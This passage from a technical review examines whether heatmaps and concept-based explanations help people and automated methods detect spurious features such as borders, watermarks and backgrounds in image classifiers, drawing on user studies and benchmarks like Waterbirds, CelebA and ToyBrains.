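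They also checked that the networks differed. Cropping off the border lowered the first network's score for the target class by 31 percent on average, and by at least 20 percent on every picture in the study. The second network's score changed by less than 2 percent.

The 125 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and didn't need to know anything about AI. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five types of explanation. Each person saw explanations for seven pictures from each network and was asked, for each picture, whether the black border had affected the prediction.

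One group saw concept explanations, made with Concept Relevance Propagation and reference samples chosen by relevance. The other groups saw ordinary heatmaps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, Grad-CAM, SHAP or Integrated Gradients. Grad-CAM weights a late layer's activation maps by their gradients. SHAP estimates each region's contribution by greying out combinations of regions. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as a blank image gradually turns into the real one.

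| Explanation | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept explanations | 80.9 | 76.1 | 64.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7 | 70.5 | 64.9 |
| SHAP | 58.3 | 74.2 | 67.7 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 56.6 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7 | 77.0 | 70.7 |

*All figures in percent. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50. Participants rated their own confidence and the clarity of the explanations.*

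With concept explanations, people recognised 89.1 percent of the cases where the border mattered (the true positive rate) and 72.6 percent of the cases where it didn't (the true negative rate). The rates for Grad-CAM were 74.9 and 52.6 percent. The true positive rate was higher than the true negative rate for every method, so people tended to say the border mattered, perhaps because the question had drawn their attention to it.

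People's impressions did not match their accuracy. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident but the least accurate. Those who saw concept explanations were the most accurate but found the explanations the least clear, and the researchers suggest that the amount of information may have overwhelmed some of them.

The comparison with heatmaps was not entirely fair, because only the concept explanations came with text labels. They showed four concepts, each with its own heatmap, reference pictures and a short label. A program called MILAN suggested the labels, and the researchers, who knew about the border, refined them where they thought it necessary. If a label mentioned a border or a frame, participants could have answered by reading it. Testing concept explanations without labels would show how much of the advantage came from the pictures.

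The researchers also say they chose 25 people per group so that the differences in accuracy would be statistically significant. If they chose that number after seeing some results, the reported significance is overstated, but a 17-point lead over Grad-CAM is still unlikely to be due to chance.

The cases were unusually clear-cut, since the border always had either a large effect or almost none. Many real artifacts fall in between.

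### What these error rates would mean in an audit

The border mattered in half of the study's cases, but an auditor checking many classes would probably find that few of them used a given artifact. Suppose 5 of 100 classes use it, and the auditor judges each class as accurately as the participants with concept explanations judged pictures. The auditor would correctly flag $5 \times 0.891$, or 4 to 5, of the classes that use the artifact. They would also wrongly flag $95 \times 0.274$, or about 26, of the others, so only about 15 percent of the flags would be right.

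In general, if a share $\pi$ of the classes use the artifact, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{\pi\, t}{\pi\, t + (1 - \pi)(1 - n)},$$

where $t$ is the true positive rate and $n$ the true negative rate. With $\pi = 0.5$, as in the study, it would be 76 percent. With Grad-CAM's rates and $\pi = 0.05$, it would be 8 percent.

This is only an illustration, because the study tested judgements of single pictures with one artifact. An auditor could look at several pictures per class. If the auditor made two independent judgements and flagged a class only when both were positive, there would be about 4 correct flags and 7 false ones. In practice, a misleading explanation for one picture may well recur on the next picture of the same class, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

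Fewer than 1 in 100 of the classes that the person didn't flag would use the artifact. Explanations with these error rates are therefore more useful for narrowing 100 classes to a shortlist of about 30 than for deciding which classes use the artifact. The auditor could then test the shortlisted classes by removing the artifact and checking whether the predictions change.

### When nobody names the artifact

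Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that telling participants about the border may have affected the results. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines the case where the person doesn't know which artifact to look for. Its example is an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

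They planted three signals in training images: a hospital's text tag, vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each signal appeared with only one class. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising ten dog breeds.

To confirm that a network relied on a signal $c$, they added it to images that the network $f$ had not assigned to the associated class $j$, and measured how often the answer changed to $j$:

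$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

They called a network "spurious" if the score was above 0.85 and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. So a spurious network's answer changed in more than 85% of cases, which is much stronger evidence of dependence than a fall in the class score.

They tested four kinds of heatmap, including Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. They scored each heatmap by its visual similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the planted signal, with a score of 1 meaning the two were identical. For the spurious bone-age networks, the heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 when the signal was the tag, but only 0.13 to 0.21 when it was the blur. Heatmaps can therefore point to a visible artifact if the person looks at an image that contains it.

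But the heatmaps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. For normal bone-age networks, the similarity to the ideal "tag" heatmap was still 0.46 to 0.61. An engineer who saw a bright tag could therefore easily conclude that the network used it when it didn't, much as the participants in the border study often blamed the border.

Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from spurious and normal networks on images without the tag, to imitate an engineer who has only ordinary images. They conclude that the heatmaps would not reveal the problem. Their results are less decisive, because on the bone-age task the similarity for three of the four methods was only 0.35 to 0.39, which they class as weak. The heatmaps did differ, but judging whether that difference is meaningful requires knowing how much the heatmaps of two normal networks differ from each other. In any case, the engineer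 has no normal network for comparison.

The researchers also tested TCAV, which takes a concept vector and measures how a class score responds to a small step along it. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when they tested for those concepts, and it produced fewer false alarms than heatmaps. When they tested only the bones that a radiologist would look at, they found no significant difference between the normal and spurious networks. TCAV failed to detect the blur even when they tested for it directly.

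The third kind of explanation ranks the training images by their estimated influence on a prediction. For a spurious network, images with the tag ranked near the top, but only if the researchers had chosen a test image that also had the tag. With all three kinds of explanation, the engineer therefore has to pick the right image or concept before they can see the artifact.

Finding concepts automatically may not solve this. Adebayo and colleagues also tried the first step of a method that cuts images into segments and treats the segments as possible concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

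### Warned and unwarned participants

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge a dog-breed classifier. They told only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Normal, unwarned | Spurious, unwarned | Normal, warned | Spurious, warned |
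|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

*Median ratings. Lower ratings are better for the spurious classifier.*

The researchers conclude that unwarned participants didn't clearly reject the spurious classifier with any explanation, and that warned participants clearly rejected it only with TCAV. The medians partly support a milder conclusion, that even unwarned participants had some doubts when given SmoothGrad or TCAV. With either method, their median rating was a point lower for the spurious classifier than for the normal one. But the spurious classifier's median was still 3, the middle of the scale, and doubts that mild wouldn't stop a hospital from using a faulty classifier.

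With TCAV, the median ratings of the two classifiers differed by one point, with or without the warning. The warning lowered both ratings, so it may have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling the classifiers apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

Recommending a classifier is also a different task from spotting an artifact. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in its pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some participants in the dog-breed study may likewise have noticed the artifact and recommended the classifier anyway.

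The border study avoids this problem by asking directly about the border, but the question reveals the artifact. In both studies, a concept-based method helped people more than heatmaps did when they knew what might be wrong. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test Concept Relevance Propagation, so their results don't show how well it would work for people who hadn't been warned.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies directly to their paper, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations after all. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. But a person may not notice an artifact even if the explanation contains enough information to reveal it.

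### Choosing from a list of possible features

Researchers can give people a partial hint about an artifact by listing several features and asking which ones a network uses. Sixt and colleagues did this with 240 participants and pictures of two invented animals made of blocks. The animals differed in the position of their legs, but their colour also helped predict which animal was shown. Changing the legs altered 42 percent of the network's answers, compared with 7 percent for colour and fewer than 3 percent for the background.

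Some participants saw concepts that an algorithm had found in the network, each illustrated with example pictures. Others saw only a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's score, and they did better. A third group saw pictures altered to change the network's score. Overall, this group did about as well as the grid group, but it did better on some features.

This result is a reason not to assume that concept explanations help, but it may reflect weak concepts. The five concepts that Sixt and colleagues presented had correlations of only 0.21 to 0.34 with the network's score, so they described its decisions poorly. Uninformative explanations can also make people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions, as they did in an experiment reported in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025).

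Some newer studies still tell participants what kind of problem to look for. In *DEXTER* (2025), 100 crowd workers rated written reports about a classifier on how well they reflected the presence or absence of gender bias. The task in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) is closer to an audit, because participants knew what kind of fault to look for but not which concepts were faulty. They read about a model that used snow to recognise wolves, then looked through the concepts a model had learned and marked those that seemed irrelevant.

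Most studies with doctors don't test whether they can spot artifacts. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found six studies of concept-based explanations. In the largest, with 46 participants, doctors judged explanations based on anatomy and image quality useful in 75 percent of cases. But an explanation limited to clinical concepts could be useful to doctors and still leave out an artifact such as a plaster.

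### Backgrounds that people overlook

Reference samples are supposed to reveal an artifact by repeating it. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) tested whether people object to this repetition. The study showed 59 participants a photograph of a person near railway tracks, a simulated AI's decision about whether the situation was dangerous, and five other photographs that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job.

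The five photographs either kept or varied the person's distance from the tracks, direction, action and background. Distance matters for danger, and people rated the AI at 60.1 when the distance stayed the same and 48.5 when it varied. The background was irrelevant, so people should have rated the AI higher when it varied, but the ratings did not differ significantly (55.0 for the same background and 53.6 for varied ones).

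When the distance varied, people gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. This is what one would expect from an AI that uses the background as a shortcut in place of the distance. Of the 59 people, 40 had no clear preference about the background, 14 preferred it to stay the same, and 5 preferred it to vary.

An instruction video had warned everyone that concept images could be too similar. Real artifacts, such as sunny weather in otherwise different scenes, might also be harder to notice than the repeated backgrounds were. An earlier study, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025), similarly found that people preferred precise concepts and didn't distinguish useful generalisations from wrong ones.

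The participants were not railway or AI experts, and nobody asked them whether the AI used the background. Müller and Klausing suggest that they may have noticed the repetition but ignored it because they were thinking about danger. An auditor with a more specific question might do better. Müller and Klausing also argue that the studies by Achtibat and by Adebayo used artifacts that are easy to isolate, whereas a background fills a scene that also contains relevant features.

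### Whether a reverse search avoids the problem

Someone who starts from channel 361 already knows to look for white lettering. For each class the search returns, the question is whether the network uses lettering there, which is much like the question in the border study. The search also supplies images that contain the lettering, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on luck to find them. Adebayo and colleagues say that heatmaps need such images, and that the explanation must be for the class associated with the artifact, so their objection has little force against this part of the search.

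The objection is stronger when applied to how the search begins. Achtibat and colleagues would have had no reason to look for a watermark if their image of a safe had not contained one. An auditor could go through the reference samples of every channel, but VGG-16 has 4,224 channels in its convolutional layers. Even at ten seconds each, this would take almost 12 hours, and the auditor would still have to recognise an artifact without having been alerted to it. Searching by text or setting aside neurons that match no expected concept shortens the list, but a person still has to judge what remains.

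The objection also applies when the auditor asks what else triggers a known concept. A person who expects lettering might see the letters in channel 361's reference samples and miss the whiskers, or fail to question a background that appears in all of them. A simple check would be to show the samples to someone who doesn't know about the watermark.

An artifact such as blur is hard to spot in the explanations even for someone who knows about it, since neither the heatmaps nor TCAV detected it reliably. The auditor could instead blur the backgrounds of images from many classes and record which class scores rise, as Dreyer and colleagues did with timestamps. Someone would have to think of blur first, but they could run this test without seeing it in an explanation.

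## Tests on data where the spurious feature is known

The border and dog-breed studies tested people on classifiers with planted artifacts. Researchers can also use planted artifacts to test the search methods. Because they know which feature is spurious, they can check whether a method ranks it near the top and whether the method also flags features the network ignores.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

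Many of these tests use one of two image collections. One is Waterbirds, which Chen and colleagues used. Researchers made it by pasting birds from one photograph collection onto landscapes from another. The background matches the bird in 95 percent of the training images but only half of the test images, so a classifier that used only the background would do no better than guessing on the test images.

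CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. The usual task is to tell whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Researchers select the training pictures so that hair colour and gender have a correlation of 0.95. The test set includes only 180 blond men but 9,767 women who aren't blond.

A classifier could get every blond man wrong and still have high overall accuracy, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, as in the tests on comments and biographies. Here the groups are the four combinations of label and spurious feature. One CelebA network had an overall accuracy of 95.3 percent and a worst-group accuracy of 43.4 percent.

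### Ranking concepts by how they would correct a mistake

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) looked for the spurious feature without labels for it. They started with a trained network and a set of pictures with ordinary class labels, such as "waterbird".

They first collected the pictures that the network classified as waterbirds and cut patches out of them. They recorded each patch's activations in the last layer before the class scores, where no activation is negative. This gives a matrix $A$ with one row per patch, which they approximated as

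$$A \approx U W^\top, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0 .$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and $U$ records how much of each concept a patch contains. Because no entry can be negative, concepts can only add to each other, so features such as sea and plumage tend to end up in separate columns. The researchers extracted ten concepts per class.

They then ranked the concepts using the network's mistakes. An image of a waterbird that the network missed probably still has waterbird features but lacks water. A landbird that the network called a waterbird has no waterbird features, so water in the background is a likely cause. Correcting the first mistake should add the water concept, and correcting the second should remove it.

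To imitate a correction, the researchers left the network's weights alone and changed the activations $a$ in the direction that reduces the error $L$:

$$a' = a - d\, \nabla_a L .$$

They set any negative values to zero and worked out which concepts were active before and after the step. If $I_k(a)$ is 1 when concept $k$ is active and 0 otherwise, the concept's score is

$$S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big( \underset{\text{missed cases}}{\text{mean}}\big[I_k(a') - I_k(a)\big] + \underset{\text{false alarms}}{\text{mean}}\big[I_k(a) - I_k(a')\big] \Big).$$

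Suppose the network missed 20 waterbirds, and the sea concept is active on 4 of them before the step and 18 after it. The first term is 14/20, or 0.7. If the concept is active on 9 of 10 false alarms before the step and 3 after it, the second term is 0.6 and the score is 0.65. The researchers flagged concepts that scored above 0.55.

They set $d$ to 20,000, because the score became more reliable as the step grew and then levelled off. With a step this long, the score may measure something simpler than it appears to. In an ordinary ResNet with two classes, only a linear calculation remains above this layer, and the step becomes

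$$a' = a + d\,(1 - p_y)(w_y - w_o),$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct class, and $w_y$ and $w_o$ are the weights of the correct class and the other one. Every missed waterbird therefore moves in the same direction, and the step probably swamps the original activations. The score would then depend mostly on which concepts were active before the step. For a concept that supports "waterbird", it would be roughly

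$$S_k \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - P(\text{active} \mid \text{missed}) + P(\text{active} \mid \text{false alarm})\big).$$

On this reading, a concept that is equally common in both kinds of mistake scores 0.5, which is not far below the threshold.

### How well the flagged concepts matched

On Waterbirds, the method flagged about four concepts per network, most commonly dense vegetation for landbirds and open water for waterbirds. Patches that strongly activated concepts above the threshold were, on average, more than 80 percent background. But the researchers chose the threshold after comparing scores with the known spurious features, which an auditor of a new dataset couldn't do. CelebA is a fairer test because the researchers reused the Waterbirds settings.

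They also measured how strongly each concept's activity on the test pictures correlated with the spurious feature, ignoring the sign. If a concept is active on 70 percent of pictures with water and 30 percent of pictures with land, and the two backgrounds are equally common, the correlation is 0.4.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Correlation, flagged | Correlation, others | Significant, flagged | Significant, others |
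|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 0.389 | 0.154 | 98% | 79% |
| CelebA | Gender | 0.163 | 0.124 | 97% | 77% |

*"Others" are all remaining pairs of a concept and a spurious feature. The correlations are averages over the statistically significant pairs only.*

Significance alone identifies very little here, because more than three quarters of the other pairs were also significant. The test statistic is the number of pictures times the squared correlation, and it must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. With 5,000 pictures, a correlation of 0.03 gives 4.5, so a concept active on 51.5 percent of pictures with water and 48.5 percent of pictures with land would pass.

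The size of the correlation is more useful. On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts clearly track the background better than the others. On CelebA, the difference is only 0.039, while the correlations within each group typically vary by about 0.08. The flagged concepts still rank higher than chance would explain, but a flag is only weak evidence that a concept tracks gender.

Vitry and colleagues suggest that gender affects many parts of a face, so no concept made from small patches can capture it. The flagged concepts included lips, eye make-up and hairlines. Only one had a fairly good correlation, 0.318, and it responded to the picture's background colour.

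One concept flagged for "blond" mostly showed long blond hair. The researchers think it may represent the hair's length or shape, but it could also be legitimate evidence that the method flagged by mistake. The ranking assumes that a missed case still contains the legitimate evidence for its class. If a blond person's hair is in shadow, the network may miss the case because that evidence is faint. The correcting step would then add the blond-hair concept, just as it adds water to a missed waterbird.

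### Removing the flagged concepts

To test whether the flagged concepts affected predictions, Vitry and colleagues subtracted them from each test picture's activations and rescaled the result to the original length. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

| Dataset | Concepts removed | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | None | 82.1 | 45.9 |
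| Waterbirds | Flagged | 86.4 | 63.8 |
| Waterbirds | Random | 84.8 | 43.7 |
| CelebA | None | 95.3 | 43.4 |
| CelebA | Flagged | 94.9 | 53.8 |
| CelebA | Random | 94.1 | 45.4 |

*Accuracy in percent, averaged over ten networks.*

Removing the flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. On Waterbirds, removing random concepts didn't help the worst group, so the gain came from choosing the right concepts. Random removal did raise overall accuracy by 2.7 points, more than half as much as removing the flagged concepts did.

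The CelebA result is less certain, because the worst-group accuracy after random removal has a range of ±17.9 points. The paper describes its ranges as standard errors, but a standard error that large is impossible for ten accuracies between 0 and 100, so the ranges are presumably standard deviations. If so, random removal probably did as well as targeted removal in some of the runs.

Methods that retrain the network with labels for the spurious feature do much better. The best in the paper's comparison reached about 93 percent accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds and 89 percent on CelebA, although the Waterbirds figure comes from a larger network. Chen and colleagues' transcoder gained 23 points on waterbirds pictured against land, but someone had to sort the training pictures by background first.

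A third dataset shows that removing a concept can hurt accuracy even when the concept matches the spurious feature well. It contains handwritten digits, each usually in its own colour. When the researchers searched with randomly coloured digits, the flagged concepts had a correlation of 0.40 with the spurious colours, about the same as for backgrounds on Waterbirds. But removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2 to 15.0 percent. The researchers suggest that the concepts mixed colour with the digit's shape, so removing them also removed useful information about shape.

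The researchers also tested networks trained on digits with no link to colour. The method still flagged one or two concepts per network on average, although none scored above 0.7. Removing the flagged concepts cut worst-group accuracy from 88.3 percent to 82.4 or 75.5 percent, depending on which pictures the researchers had searched. An auditor who always removes flagged concepts would therefore damage sound networks.

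### Pictures with a known cause for everything

Researchers using Waterbirds know which feature is spurious but not how much a network should rely on it. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) wanted a test with a correct numerical answer for every concept, so they used ToyBrains, a program that draws small pictures of shapes as stand-ins for brain scans. Sixteen attributes set the position, colour and intensity of the shapes.

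A causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, determines both the picture and a yes-or-no outcome that resembles a diagnosis. The researchers gave the variables these roles:

| Role | Number | Affects the picture | Affects the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| True signal | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Confounder | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Visible but irrelevant | 13 | Yes | No |
| Affects only the outcome | 3 | No | Yes |
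| Correlated bystander | 60 | No | No |
| Unrelated | 22 | No | No |

The true signal is like an undiscovered sign of disease, so the methods have no access to it and have to use the outcome instead. The confounders are like a patient's sex or the hospital, which can affect both the scan and the diagnosis. Each bystander has a correlation of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 with one of the concepts that do affect the picture.

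The probability of a positive outcome is

$$P(y = 1) = \sigma\Big(\beta_d l_d + \beta_1 c_1 + \beta_2 c_2 + \sum_{i=3}^{5} \beta_i c_i\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $l_d$ is the true signal, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the confounders, and the last three concepts affect only the outcome. By changing the first three $\beta$ values, the researchers created six scenarios. In one of them the true signal has no effect on the outcome, so a network can do well only by using the confounders.

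They defined the true importance of a variable $z$ for a layer $H$ as

$$\text{Imp}(z) = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[H \mid \text{do}(z)]\big)}{\text{Var}(H)} .$$

Here $\text{do}(z)$ means setting $z$ by hand and letting everything else vary. Suppose a unit's average activation is 3 when a circle is red and 1 when it is blue, and both colours are equally common. The variance of these averages is 1, so if the unit's total variance is 4, the colour has an importance of 0.25. The 85 concepts in the last three rows of the table never affect the picture, which is the network's only input, so their importance is exactly zero.

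To score a method, the researchers scaled its importances and the true ones so that each set added up to 1. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the share of credit that went to the wrong concepts. If the true shares are 60, 40 and 0 percent and a method gives 40, 30 and 30, the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3)$, or 0.3.

### Why bystanders get credit

Many methods test one concept at a time. For instance, a linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a concept from a layer's activations, and researchers often treat the probe's accuracy as a measure of the concept's importance.

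Suppose a layer responds to a person's sex, which explains 50 percent of the layer's variance. Income has a correlation of 0.6 with sex but no influence of its own on the layer. Tested alone, income still explains $0.6^2 \times 50$, or 18 percent, because knowing someone's income helps one guess their sex. Testing both concepts together avoids this, but the result depends on who gets the credit for the part they share:

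| Way of giving credit | Sex | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Each concept alone | 50 | 18 |
| What each adds to the other (partial $R^2$) | 32 | 0 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | 41 | 9 |
| Strongest first (ICON) | 50 | 0 |

ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts) uses partial least squares, which finds the combination of concepts and the combination of units that vary together most, subtracts them, and repeats on what is left. Within each combination, ICON starts with the concept that has the largest weight and credits it with all the variance it can explain. It credits each later concept only with the additional variance that concept explains.

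Rane and colleagues compared ICON with seven other methods on 90 networks, giving each method 500 pictures and 30 of the concepts.

| Layer | ICON's error | Best other method's error |
|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Second from last | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output score | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The bystanders explain much of the difference. As their correlation with a real influence rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance linear probes gave them rose by a factor of 8 to 12, while the importance ICON gave them rose by a factor of 1.2 at most. The correlation didn't distort partial $R^2$, but even at zero correlation partial $R^2$ gave irrelevant concepts several times as much importance as ICON did, and it needed about 5,000 pictures to match the accuracy ICON reached in the second-to-last layer with about 250.

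The other methods' errors also grew more than ICON's as the list of concepts got longer. With all 100 concepts, their errors in the second-to-last layer ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, while ICON's stayed near 0.20. This matters for an auditor who doesn't know what to look for and so tests many concepts.

The comparison is a little unfair to linear probes and concept vectors. Their scores don't measure shares of variance, so part of their error comes from the difference in scale, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge. ICON still assigned about a third of the credit to the wrong concepts in the third-to-last layer, where its error was 0.34.

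The simulation also suits ICON's rule for dividing importance between correlated concepts. The variables that affect the picture are independent, so a network never uses two correlated concepts at once. If a network used both sex and income, ICON would assign the shared part to whichever was stronger and understate the other's importance. ICON can also assign importance to a concept that has no influence if the one that does isn't on the list. In the example, an auditor with no data on sex would get an importance of 18 percent for income.

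Even a perfect importance score for an inner layer doesn't show what the prediction depends on. The visible but irrelevant concepts had 72 to 84 percent of the true importance in the third-to-last layer but only 1 or 2 percent in the output score, because the networks had discarded most of the information about them by then. The researchers therefore recommend following a concept through several layers to see whether it still affects the output.

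### From drawings to skin images and brain scans

Rane and colleagues ran a similar test on skin images. They made versions of the dataset with a black microscope-style circle added to between 0 and 90 percent of the melanomas, and trained a VGG-16 on each version. The listed concepts and diagnoses explained part of the model's output scores, and the circle's share of that part rose from about 0 to 43 percent as more melanomas had the circle.

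They then searched the network trained without circles, using sets of images in which the circle was increasingly correlated with melanoma. ICON gave the circle less than 1 percent of the importance in the last two layers every time. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation, to as much as 12 percent, even though the network had not changed.

The researchers treat the circle's true importance in this network as zero because none of the training images contained a circle. This is likely but not certain, since a network can react to something absent from its training data. Adding the circle to clean images and recording any change in the diagnosis would show whether this network does.

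Nobody knows the true importances for real brain scans, so the researchers checked ICON's results with further experiments. One network distinguished people who reported binge drinking at least weekly from those who reported never doing so, with 60.0 percent accuracy. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. When the researchers trained a new network on data in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3 percent. Most of the first network's accuracy above chance had therefore come from sex, though the new network's 3.3 points above chance suggest that a little came from elsewhere.

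Another network estimated people's ages. After age, the linear probe ranked employment status and sex highest, while ICON gave every concept except age less than 1 percent. A separate statistical test checked whether the network's estimates depended on each of eight concepts after accounting for age and the other seven. It found dependence on only three, the same three that ICON ranked highest after age.

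ICON needs labels for every concept and can't find one that nobody listed. It reports how much of a layer's variance the listed concepts leave unexplained, which was about 22 percent for the estimated ages. A large unexplained share could mean that a concept is missing or that the network represents a listed concept in a way that a linear method can't detect.

### Concept vectors that track something else

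A search can also go wrong at the start if the concept vector represents something other than the labeled concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed how easily this happens by training probes without any examples of the concept they were supposed to detect.

They first trained an ordinary probe on the activations of a ResNet50, using 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then ran it on more pictures without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing horses. Finally, they trained a second probe to tell these false positives from other pictures without horses. The second probe's training data contained no horses, so it could learn only what the false positives had in common, which might be grass or fences.

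They repeated this for 148 concepts. The ordinary probes averaged 81 percent accuracy, and the probes trained without examples of the concept averaged 74 percent. Guessing gives 50 percent, so features that merely accompany or resemble a concept were enough to produce about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over guessing.

The two vectors for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which are different objects from the same kind of room. Some of this similarity is expected, because the second probe was trained on pictures selected using the first. The false positives may also have included cows, in which case the second probe could have learned about legs and hooves, which are better evidence of a horse than grass is, though not proof.

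Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested the problem more directly by putting the objects on random backgrounds, which lowered the ordinary probes' accuracy from 83 to 55 percent. Some of the objects filled as little as 1 percent of the picture, so a random background could lower even a good probe's accuracy, but a result this close to guessing suggests that the probes relied heavily on the background.

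Training vectors to match the outline of the object helped only a little. The best version scored 61 percent on random backgrounds and 73 percent on ordinary ones. Vectors computed as the difference between the average activations with and without the concept did no better than the ordinary probes. These vectors are equivalent to the signal vectors that Pahde and colleagues recommend for corrections. They include everything that tends to accompany the concept, so an auditor who used one to search for horses could get a list of classes that contain pastures.

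Rane and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with CelebA, where beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The vectors for the two concepts pointed in nearly the same direction, and pushing an image generator towards "necktie" also gave people facial hair. An auditor can't detect this overlap, or the misaligned vectors that weakened RR-ClArC, from classification accuracy alone.

### How much correlation is too much

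In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the point at which correlated concepts become hard to separate. They generated about 382,000 sentences with four known properties: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment, and domain (such as news or science). They then made two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together increasingly often.

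At each level of correlation, they trained probes and several types of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two language models. For each property, they found the single feature that matched it best and recorded the correlation between the two. Probes and SpADE, one of the autoencoders, did equally well until the correlation between the properties in the training data reached 0.5, and then got worse. Probes still did best overall up to a correlation of 0.9.

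SSAE, a type of autoencoder, kept its accuracy even at a correlation of 1.0. It learns from the differences between paired inputs instead of from single inputs, so an auditor could use it only with suitable pairs, such as the same landscape with and without a bird.

The correlations in standard image tests are well above 0.5. If a dataset has equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, and the background matches the bird 95 percent of the time, the correlation between background and bird type is 0.9. The 0.5 limit comes from short artificial sentences and may not apply to images, but it is a reason to collect exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, before fitting a concept vector.

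Even when a feature matched only one property, changing it often affected others. Mueller and colleagues increased the activation of the best feature for each property and used classifiers on the model's last layer to measure the effect on every property. They divided the effect on the intended property by the total effect on unrelated ones. For a standard autoencoder on the smaller model, this ratio averaged about 0.3, so the unintended effects added up to roughly three times the intended one.

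### Changing the pictures used for the search

The choice of dataset can change the result even if the network and the method stay the same. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues used two collections of labelled pictures, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same scene-recognition network.

When 123 of the network's neurons were labelled once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, 60 got very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Explanations of whole classes changed too. With ADE20k, the concepts that best predicted "hockey arena" included an ice rink and a scoreboard, while with Pascal they were a plaything and a road.

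The researchers also fitted vectors for 32 concepts in each collection. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 in ADE20k and 0.88 in Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1, so they pointed in almost unrelated directions. They may still detect the same thing, because many directions can separate the same two groups of pictures. Testing the ADE20k vectors on Pascal would show how much the difference in direction matters.

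One likely cause is that the collections contain different things. Dogs appear in 12 percent of the Pascal pictures but 0.5 percent of the ADE20k pictures, and "dog" was among the main concepts for "corn field" only with Pascal. A neuron that responds to watermarks would likewise get some other label if the search pictures contained no watermarks.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend searching with data similar to the network's training data. Such data is more likely to contain the artifacts the network learned, but it will also contain the training data's correlations. The experiments with random backgrounds and correlated sentences suggest adding pictures that break those correlations. For a watermark search, these could be unwatermarked pictures of cartons and watermarked pictures of objects that usually appear without watermarks.
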